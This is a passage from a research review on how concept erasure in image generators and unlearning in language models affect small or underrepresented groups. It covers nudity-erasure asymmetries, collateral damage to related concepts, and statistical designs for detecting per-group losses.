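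Wei, Nakashima and Garcia acknowledge that the averages look small but argue that individual cases can be striking. For example, after ESD erased clocks, pictures of "two people" riding an elephant looked more like the pictures of two men. But this case was hand-picked, so it can't show how often this happens.

They also calculated the scores with SSIM, which compares the brightness and structure of two pictures patch by patch. By that measure, gender bias fell in 13 of the same 20 comparisons. Whether gender bias appears to rise or fall therefore depends on the similarity measure.

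### Similarity is not a head count

Neither measure records what gender or ethnicity a viewer would see. Two pictures can be similar because of their backgrounds or clothes. All the pictures in a comparison also come from the same edited model, so if erasure changes how the model draws women, the score can change even if the neutral pictures show the same people as before.

FMN's apparent improvement may reflect a general loss of drawing ability. Its ability to draw randomly chosen concepts fell by 10 to 36 points, depending on the kind of concept. If a model draws everybody worse, its pictures of different groups may differ less.

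Counting people would answer the question more directly. Gandikota and colleagues counted men and women in 250 pictures for each of 35 professions. In the original model, only 6% of the pictures of a "CEO" showed women. They used UCE to push each profession towards an even split, and the average deviation from that split fell from 0.67 to 0.22. When the same edit also erased artists' styles and nudity, the deviation was 0.27, so an engineer can erase concepts and reduce gender bias at the same time. The experiment doesn't show how erasure affects gender balance without that correction.

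Counts of who appears in the pictures can be unreliable too. Gandikota and colleagues used CLIP to sort people into two genders, and they did not count ethnicity because they considered automatic classification too error-prone. In the redistribution study described earlier, CLIP misclassified three-quarters of the old women, so a count based on it could easily miss a change in how often older women appear.

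### Nudity on female and male bodies

There is a much larger difference between groups in how well erasure works on nudity. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 4,703 pictures from a standard set of risky prompts and ran an automatic nudity detector on them. Their own method, RECE, applies UCE, searches for inputs that still bring the erased concept back, and erases those as well. The first two columns count exposed breasts or chests together with genitals:

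| Method | Female body parts | Male body parts | Female genitals | Male genitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 204 | 56 | 21 | 10 |
| ESD | 15 (−93%) | 13 (−77%) | 1 | 5 |
| UCE | 37 (−82%) | 27 (−52%) | 6 | 8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77 (−62%) | 37 (−34%) | 5 | 3 |
| CA | 7 (−97%) | 19 (−66%) | 1 | 10 |
| RECE | 8 (−96%) | 10 (−82%) | 0 | 4 |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 (−76%) | 4 (−93%) | 9 | 0 |

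Five of the six methods removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. The same pattern mostly holds for genitals alone, which matters because many people wouldn't call a bare male chest nudity. CA cut the count of female genitals from 21 to 1 and left the male count at 10.

Gong and colleagues blame a bias in the original model. When they gave it the prompt "nudity" 60 times, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male one. Erasing the model's concept of "nudity" therefore mostly erases female nudity, and RECE's search has the same bias because it starts from the same word. Other work supports this. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) found that the concept "nudity" correlated highly with "female breast". *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models cropped 54% of male nudes at the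 waist and sometimes drew female genitals on men, and inferred that the training data contained more female nudity.

If that is right, erasure was least complete for the version of the concept that was rarer in the training data. The counts don't show whether clothed women also appeared less often or were drawn worse.

The asymmetry doesn't appear consistently in newer tests. *ScaleErasure* (2026) applied several of the same methods to a generator that builds a picture at increasing resolutions instead of removing noise. ESD cut detections of female breasts by 73% and of male breasts by 68%. With UCE, female detections rose from 283 to 303 while male detections fell from 28 to 13. RECE also cut male detections by a larger share than female ones. The asymmetry seems to depend on the generator as well as the method, though 28 male detections are too few for a precise estimate.

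*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tested erasing "naked woman" and "naked man" separately in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both methods it compared break the model's activations into thousands of features and suppress those tied to the target. When the older method, SAeUron, targeted naked men, female detections fell from 340 to 242, while male detections rose from 14 to 15. The paper's own method, which trains the features to keep the two concepts apart, removed all 14 male detections, but female detections still fell by 22%.

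The detector is unreliable. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that covered people, armour and puppets can trigger it. The paper counts only recognisable explicit anatomy and excludes male chests.

### Erasing nudity and losing people

Sometimes the edited model stops drawing people properly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, erased nudity with nine existing methods and then asked for ordinary pictures of a person. They measured the share of pictures that CLIP matched to "person" more closely than to 80 unrelated labels. The original model scored 0.97. Most of the methods stayed above 0.75, but AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which are designed to resist attempts to bring the concept back, scored 0.36 and 0.11. The standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 0.314 to about 0.29 for both.

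People who inspected the pictures also found that existing methods often removed the person. With STEREO, figures were usually present but barely recognisable. The size of the loss is less certain. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, AdvUnlearn scored 0.80 and the original model scored 0.47. They say the ranking of methods stayed consistent, but these scores contradict that.

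This probably happens because nudity nearly always appears with people. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that SalUn, which learns what to forget from unsafe pictures, came to associate the whole human body with nudity. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues collect harmless words that fit the pictures of the erased concept and train the model to keep its output for those words. Their model scored 0.94 on "person" and resisted attacks better than any of the others, so erasing nudity doesn't require losing people from the pictures. They didn't break down the missing people by gender or ethnicity.

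### Similar concepts and badly drawn ones

As with language models, erasing a concept does the most damage to similar concepts. In EMMA, the original model drew recognisable objects about 94% of the time. After ESD erased one object, this fell to 88% for randomly chosen objects and 75% for similar ones, such as motorcycles when the erased object was a bicycle. With MACE, the figures were 92% and 79%. Erasing one person can also degrade pictures of another, as happened with the actor Jackie Chan when UCE or ESD erased the comedian Aziz Ansari.

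*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) found similar damage with five methods. With four of them, accuracy on objects that look like the erased one fell from 85% to between 64% and 66%. The fifth, UCE, kept 83%, but the erased object was still recognisable in 42% of its pictures, so part of its advantage came from weaker erasure. The damage was worse for artists, with accuracy on styles similar to an erased artist's falling from 69% to 23% under a method called Receler.

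The closest thing to evidence about rare data comes from Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on 25 others, using 500 pictures of each. Most of the harm was to related concepts, so erasing one breed of spaniel made pictures of other dogs worse but didn't affect pictures of vehicles. But the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells, got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two concepts affected this way were the bell cote and the projector.

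This resembles compression, where the answers a model was least sure of changed most. The gradient-overlap account doesn't predict this pattern, because oboes and spaniels are unrelated. But the pattern rests on only two concepts, and Bui and colleagues didn't check how often either appeared in the training data. A model may draw something badly because it is rare or because it is hard to draw.

Other benchmarks are poorly suited to testing this further. Amara and colleagues left out concepts that the original models consistently struggled to draw, and EMMA left out celebrities that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably. Both choices make the tests cleaner, but they also exclude the concepts that Bui and colleagues found most fragile.

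### A partial stand-in for retraining

None of these studies retrained Stable Diffusion without the erased concept, so they can't separate the effect of the erasure method from the effect of deleting the data. Deleting pictures of clocks or logos should have almost no effect on who appears in pictures of people. Deleting every nude picture might have a larger effect, because it also removes many pictures of women.

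The closest model to a retrained one is version 2.1, whose developers filtered sexual content out of the training data. In Gong and colleagues' test, it produced 34% fewer female body parts than version 1.4 and 23% fewer male ones, a much smaller difference between the sexes than UCE or CA produced. For genitals alone, the male count fell more. By EMMA's CLIP scores, the models favoured white people over Black people by 0.031 in version 1.4 and 0.052 in version 2.1, and over Asian people by 0.021 and 0.067. Both differences between the versions are larger than any shift that erasure caused in version 1.4. Filtering may have contributed, but the versions also use different text encoders, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to filtering.

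## How can an unlearned model be tested for harm to small groups?

The studies of image generators had no retrained model to compare against. A better test scores the original, retrained and unlearned models on the same held-out items and reports each group separately. The hard part is getting enough items, enough training runs and a usable list of groups.

### What benchmarks report now

The main unlearning benchmarks for language models do not report results by group. For TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, Dorna and colleagues list four kinds of utility metric: the truth ratio, TOFU's model utility, fluency, and general tests such as MMLU. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) bring together five benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Their utility metrics include grades from a judge model and scores on general benchmarks. These are not broken down by group either, though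 they warn that an aggregate score may hide degradation in one modality, such as vision. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) still compares methods by overall scores on TOFU and MUSE.

The exceptions, which report some results by group, include the FAIRGET benchmark by Orsingher and colleagues, EMMA, *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* and *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*.

### A group's excess loss

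Research on pruning offers a measure that carries over well. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, start from the accuracy gap, which is accuracy before pruning minus accuracy after it. Write Δ for the gap on the whole test set and Δ(g) for the gap on group g. The group's excess accuracy gap is

ψ(g) = Δ(g) − Δ

A positive value means the group lost more than the model did overall. To summarise a model, they report the largest ψ(g) and the difference between the largest and smallest Δ(g).

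Unlearning involves three models, so the excess has two parts. Let O, R and U be the accuracy of the original, retrained and unlearned models on the whole test set, and O(g), R(g) and U(g) their accuracy on the group. Then

deletion excess = [O(g) − R(g)] − [O − R]

method excess = [R(g) − U(g)] − [R − U]

The two add up to the group's total excess loss. Losses are positive here, whereas they were negative in the deletion and method effects in earlier sections. In the Waterbirds test with five deleted photographs, SCRUB's accuracy was 13.1 points lower than retraining's for waterbirds on land but only 0.2 points lower overall, so the method excess is 12.9 points.

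A similar measure exists in federated learning, where many clients train one model without pooling their data. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) measures how much each remaining client's change in performance differs from the average change.

Reporting the excess without the plain gaps can mislead. If unlearning ruins the model equally for every group, every group's excess is zero. The excess also understates the difference between a large group and everyone else, because the large group pulls the average towards its own gap. If a group makes up a share s of the test, its excess is (1 − s) times the difference between its gap and everyone else's, so for a group that makes up half the test, the excess is half that difference.

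When the task is to forget a whole class, any comparison with the original model has to exclude that class. Suppose the class makes up a tenth of the test set and its accuracy falls from 90% to 0%, as intended. That adds 9 points to the overall drop in accuracy, so a retained class could lose 9 points without appearing to lose more than the average.

### Repeating the test over runs and forget sets

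Two retrained models can differ a good deal on the groups that matter most. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) retrained a CIFAR-100 classifier several times and measured accuracy on new images. Accuracy averaged 83.9% on retained classes close to the forget set, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and 83.4% on the other retained classes, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The paper's own unlearning method scored 78.2% on the close classes, about 6 points below the retrained average. A researcher who retrained only once could easily have found a loss of 2 points or of 10. Averaging over five retrained models would reduce the uncertainty in the retrained accuracy from 4.2 points to about 1.9.

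Training a second original model on the full data with a new random seed also helps, because any gap between the two originals comes from the randomness of training. This randomness matters for language models too. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) compares pairs of language models trained in the same way, except that one of each pair was also trained on some inserted test questions. The two models occasionally disagree even on questions that neither was trained on.

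The choice of forget set matters as much as the random seed. Real deletion requests are unlikely to be a random sample. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that people may react to earlier changes in the model or coordinate their requests, as when an authors' guild votes to withdraw all its members' novels. To study the worst case, they chose deletions by Shapley value, which estimates how much each example contributes to the model's performance. These deletions changed image classifiers clearly more than random ones did.

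A useful set of tests would include at least four forget sets of equal size: a random sample, one drawn mostly from the small group, one from a larger group that resembles it, and one from unrelated data. If the small group loses accuracy only when the forget set comes from its own data or from the similar group, closeness to the forget set explains the harm. If it also loses more accuracy than other groups when the model forgets unrelated data, rarity itself is probably a risk. Su and colleagues' damage predictor could help choose which forget sets to try first.

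Testing after a single round of unlearning may also miss damage that accumulates over repeated rounds. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues removed 1% of CIFAR-10 at a time for about 40 rounds. One method, BadTeach, quickly reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, while others kept accuracy steady or raised it. The paper reports only overall accuracy, but the same test could record each group's accuracy after every round.

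### What 100 test items can show

Small groups usually have few test items, and the resulting noise is large. If a model is right 80% of the time, the standard error on n = 100 items is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

The difference between two independent measurements has a standard error √2 times that of each measurement, or about 5.7 points. The two scores must differ by 1.96 × 5.7, or about 11 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A test this size would miss a true loss of 11 points about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true loss has to be about 16 points.

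A test can also provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. In TOFU, 100 questions may concern only five authors. If answers about the same author have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 21 independent questions.

A fixed cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Haruna and colleagues counted any change above 2 percentage points as meaningful. That is reasonable for their groups, which had 1,916 to 10,331 photographs, but in a group of 100, three changed answers would be enough to exceed the cut-off.

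### Comparing answers to the same items

Testing the original and unlearned models on the same questions removes much of the noise from the comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's 1947 test to compare a language model with a version that needs fewer computing resources. The test ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If neither model is better, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to favor either model.

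Suppose unlearning turns nine of a group's 100 answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The net loss is 8 points, well short of the 11 needed for independent measurements. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine of the ten being losses would be 11/1,024, or about 1%, so the loss stands out clearly. If unlearning had spoiled 19 answers and fixed 11, the net loss would be the same, but the chance of at least 19 losses in 30 changes would be 10%, because that split is less lopsided.

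When there is no true difference, the variance of the measured change is the flip rate divided by the number of items. Kübler and colleagues use this to calculate the chance of detecting a loss. For an 80% chance, and a test for losses only at the 5% level, the number of items needed is about

n = flip rate × (2.49 / loss)²

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides realistic flip rates from 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. The median flip rate was 12%, and a quarter of the comparisons had a rate of at least 22.5%. The last column below assumes 80% accuracy and a different set of questions for each model.

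| True loss in the group | Same items, 12% flips | Same items, 22.5% flips | Different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75 | 140 | 198 |
| 5 points | 297 | 557 | 792 |
| 2 points | 1,855 | 3,478 | 4,947 |

Unlearned models may flip more answers than compressed ones, which would raise the number of test items needed. A retrained model comes from a separate training run, so it will usually disagree with the unlearned model more than the original does. Measuring the method's effect, by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, therefore takes more items than measuring the total change from the original. McNemar's test accounts only for noise from the choice of items. It can show that one unlearned model is worse than one retrained model, but only repeated runs can show that the method caused the difference.

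Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, because they cost money and add no signal. That would suit a small group for which new questions are expensive to write. But the remaining items would no longer give a fair estimate of the group's accuracy, so they should be used only to detect a change.

A test that finds no significant loss may have missed a real one, so to support a claim of no harm, researchers should choose a margin in advance and test whether they can rule out a larger loss. The same formula gives the number of items needed, with the margin in place of the loss. At a 12% flip rate, ruling out a 2-point loss takes 1,855 items, while 100 items can rule out only losses above 8.6 points. Singh applies the formula to a stricter claim, that two models differ by less than the margin in *either* direction. For that claim, the resulting number of items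 gives a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%, because two tests must both succeed.

Singh audited 16 claims of near-equal performance, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right.

### The worst of many groups

Reporting the accuracy drop in the worst-hit group produces false alarms. If unlearning harms no group and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, one per group, at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each group has 100 items and 12% of answers flip between right and wrong, the worst of the 20 groups will appear to lose about 6.5 points of accuracy on average, even though unlearning did no harm.

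*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this upward bias in every summary of group differences it examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. In one of its simulations, true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. With groups like these, chance alone typically puts the highest and lowest measured accuracy about 28 percentage points apart.

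This may explain the pruning results. Hashemizadeh and colleagues removed 92.5% of the weights from a CIFAR-100 classifier. The worst class's excess loss was 3.0 points on training images and 14.3 on new ones. Their method for limiting the excess reduced these figures to 1.6 and 13.8, and they concluded that every method they tried fails to generalise. However, CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If pruning flipped a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, the worst of 100 classes would appear to lose about 11 points by chance. The networks were over 99% accurate on the training images, so few answers could flip there. Much of the 14-point excess on new images could be noise that no method can remove.

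Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the variance expected from sampling noise. For unlearning, this means dividing each group's flip rate by its number of items, averaging the results, and subtracting that average from the variance of the groups' changes. They applied a version of this correction to an income classifier that appeared to identify a larger share of the high earners in some races and age groups than in others. After the correction, the differences between races and between age groups were no longer distinguishable from zero.

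The strictest simple rule for flagging particular groups divides the 5% level by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) below 0.0025. A group with 11 spoiled answers and one fixed has a p-value of 0.0032, so it would narrowly miss that threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag groups, is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its position divided by m, and flags that group and all those before it. If four of 20 groups have p-values of 0.01 or less, it flags all four. It aims to keep the expected share of flags that are false below 5%, rather than to prevent any false flag. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) treats this as good enough for flagging,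 because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is safe. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, offers this correction and also calculates how many items a test needs.

A tester can also use half of each group's items to find the worst group and the other half to measure its loss. This avoids the bias from picking the worst group, but leaves only half as many items for the measurement.

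For very small groups, some methods also use data from other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, which researchers otherwise tend to drop or merge into "other". *SureMap* (2024) notes that pooling groups greatly reduces noise but gives biased estimates unless all the groups are alike. If unlearning harmed one group unusually badly, pooling would move that group's estimate the most towards the average, so pooled and raw results should be reported together.

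### When nobody can retrain the model

Retraining a large language model from scratch for each test takes too much compute. If the forget set is only a few dozen short texts, testers can compare the unlearned model with the original model instead of a retrained one, unless those texts contain most of the training data about a small group.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes how researchers using TOFU repeat only the fine-tuning, with the retain set alone. This gives a real reference for the invented authors, but not for anything the model learned in its original training.

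*Hubble* (2025) fills part of that gap with pairs of language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair learned from the same English text, but one model's training data also included inserted passages, so the other shows how a model performs without them. *Hubble* tested three unlearning methods on the largest model. None produced a model that performed both like the one trained without the insertions on the forgotten text and like the model before unlearning on everything else.

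The pairs could also help answer the open question of whether unlearning damages rare knowledge more than common knowledge. The team randomly assigned inserted test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A researcher could unlearn some of these questions, then compare the damage to retained questions that appeared once with the damage to those that appeared 256 times. Because the assignment was random, the two sets should differ only in frequency.

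Small models trained on artificial facts offer more control. Iofinova and Alistarh trained their 31-million-parameter model from scratch in 24 hours on one graphics processor, so retraining it many times is practical. They describe this as trading realism for precision. Such a model can show that a mechanism exists, but the effect may differ in size in large models.

Researchers can also run a control update on the large model itself. They apply the same unlearning method to neutral text, such as ordinary documents unrelated to the forget set or the group, and stop when the weights have changed as much as they did in the real unlearning. If performance on the group drops as much as it did in the real unlearning, the damage comes from disturbing the weights at all. If it drops much less, the damage is specific to the forget set. Repeating the control with 20 different neutral texts shows how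 the real drop ranks against the others. If unlearning the forget set did no special damage, its drop would be the largest of the 21 only about 5% of the time. The control can't separate a deletion effect from a method effect, because both are specific to the forget set.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests two further checks: a null test that compares a model with itself and should find no difference, and a positive control with a known effect. For unlearning, the researcher could deliberately damage the model on the group's own data and confirm that the test detects the damage.

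Some newer tests do not need a retrained model, but like PrivLeak, they measure forgetting rather than harm to others. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), for example, checks whether the forgotten data still influence the model.

### When nobody knows who is in which group

Many data sets don't include ethnicity, religion or income, and the GDPR restricts collecting some of these details. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% of devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors.

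When group labels are missing, testers can infer them. In the United States, researchers often infer race from names and addresses, but *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that this can bias estimates of group differences, and gives bounds on the bias. Wrong guesses often make a real loss look smaller. If only 70% of the people assigned to a group belong to it, and unlearning lowers true members' scores by 10 points and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the measured loss is 7 points.

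Another workaround is to use an algorithm to find the groups on which a model performs poorly. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then clustered the test images by the classifier's internal features and predictions, together with features from a general image model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 resulting clusters, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

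That comparison is biased in favor of the clusters, because the algorithm used the classifier's predictions. In the worst cluster, the classifier labeled nearly every image positive, and 61% of them were, so its accuracy was 61%. The next two clusters, where accuracy was 76% and 77%, also tended to have higher classifier scores for an enlarged heart than other clusters. Accuracy in the other 12 ranged from 83% to 92%, a range no wider than that for the recorded groups. Some clusters also had no clear explanation in the records, so a doctor would have to look at the images to find out what they had in common.

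Subgroup discovery can still find real problems when the affected groups are unlabelled. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artificial marks to medical images and labelled only one. Comparing performance by the labelled mark missed the larger gaps that the unlabelled mark caused, but clustering found groups that reflected those gaps.

To test an unlearned model, the researcher should form clusters from the original model's features, without its predictions, and keep them fixed while measuring the change in each. This prevents either model's errors from defining the groups. Clusters still can't show whether the model lost accuracy on a legally protected group. That takes at least a small sample of people who agree to state their group.

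### Fixed tests and searches for failures

A fixed test covers only what its author thought of. A search such as the one for "knowledge holes" can find other problems, but it keeps only failures and so can't show how common they are. It works better to search first and then test what the search finds. If a search finds that an unlearned model fails on questions about edible mushrooms, the researcher can write new mushroom questions without looking at any model's answers and put them to all three models. The failure rate on the new questions is a fair estimate of the failure rate for that topic. If the unlearned model fails none of 300 such questions, its true failure rate is probably below 1%.

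All the models also need the same scoring rule, and it must credit correct answers regardless of format. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from an unmodified model's text, the model's measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If unlearning changes how a model words its answers, its score could rise or fall by as much even if its knowledge is unchanged.

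### What each test costs

| Test | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Original against unlearned model, by group | Two evaluations, no training | Total change, down to about 5 points with 300 items per group |
| Control updates on neutral text | About 20 extra unlearning runs | Whether the loss is specific to the forget set |
| Five retrained models | Five full training runs per forget set | Deletion and method effects separately |
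| Small model with artificial facts | About a day on one processor per training run | Side damage measured exactly, in a simplified setting |
| Clustering to find weak groups | One pass through the data | Unlabelled groups, some of them hard to interpret |
| Search for failures | Training a question writer against each model | That failures exist, but not how common they are |

With five random seeds and four forget sets, the full design requires five original models, 20 retrained models and 20 unlearned ones. For a model the size of Iofinova and Alistarh's, the 25 training runs would take 25 days on one processor. Privacy tests can require far more computation. Grimes and colleagues calculate that one strong membership inference attack takes 256 models and over 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method.

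Almost any researcher could run the first test in the table, because Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 models from their TOFU experiments. These models could be scored by the fictional authors' gender or birthplace without any further training. When the task is to forget 20 of the 200 authors, only 180 are left to test. A comparison of men and women would have reasonable statistical power, but many birthplaces will have only one or two authors, too few to detect anything but a very large loss.
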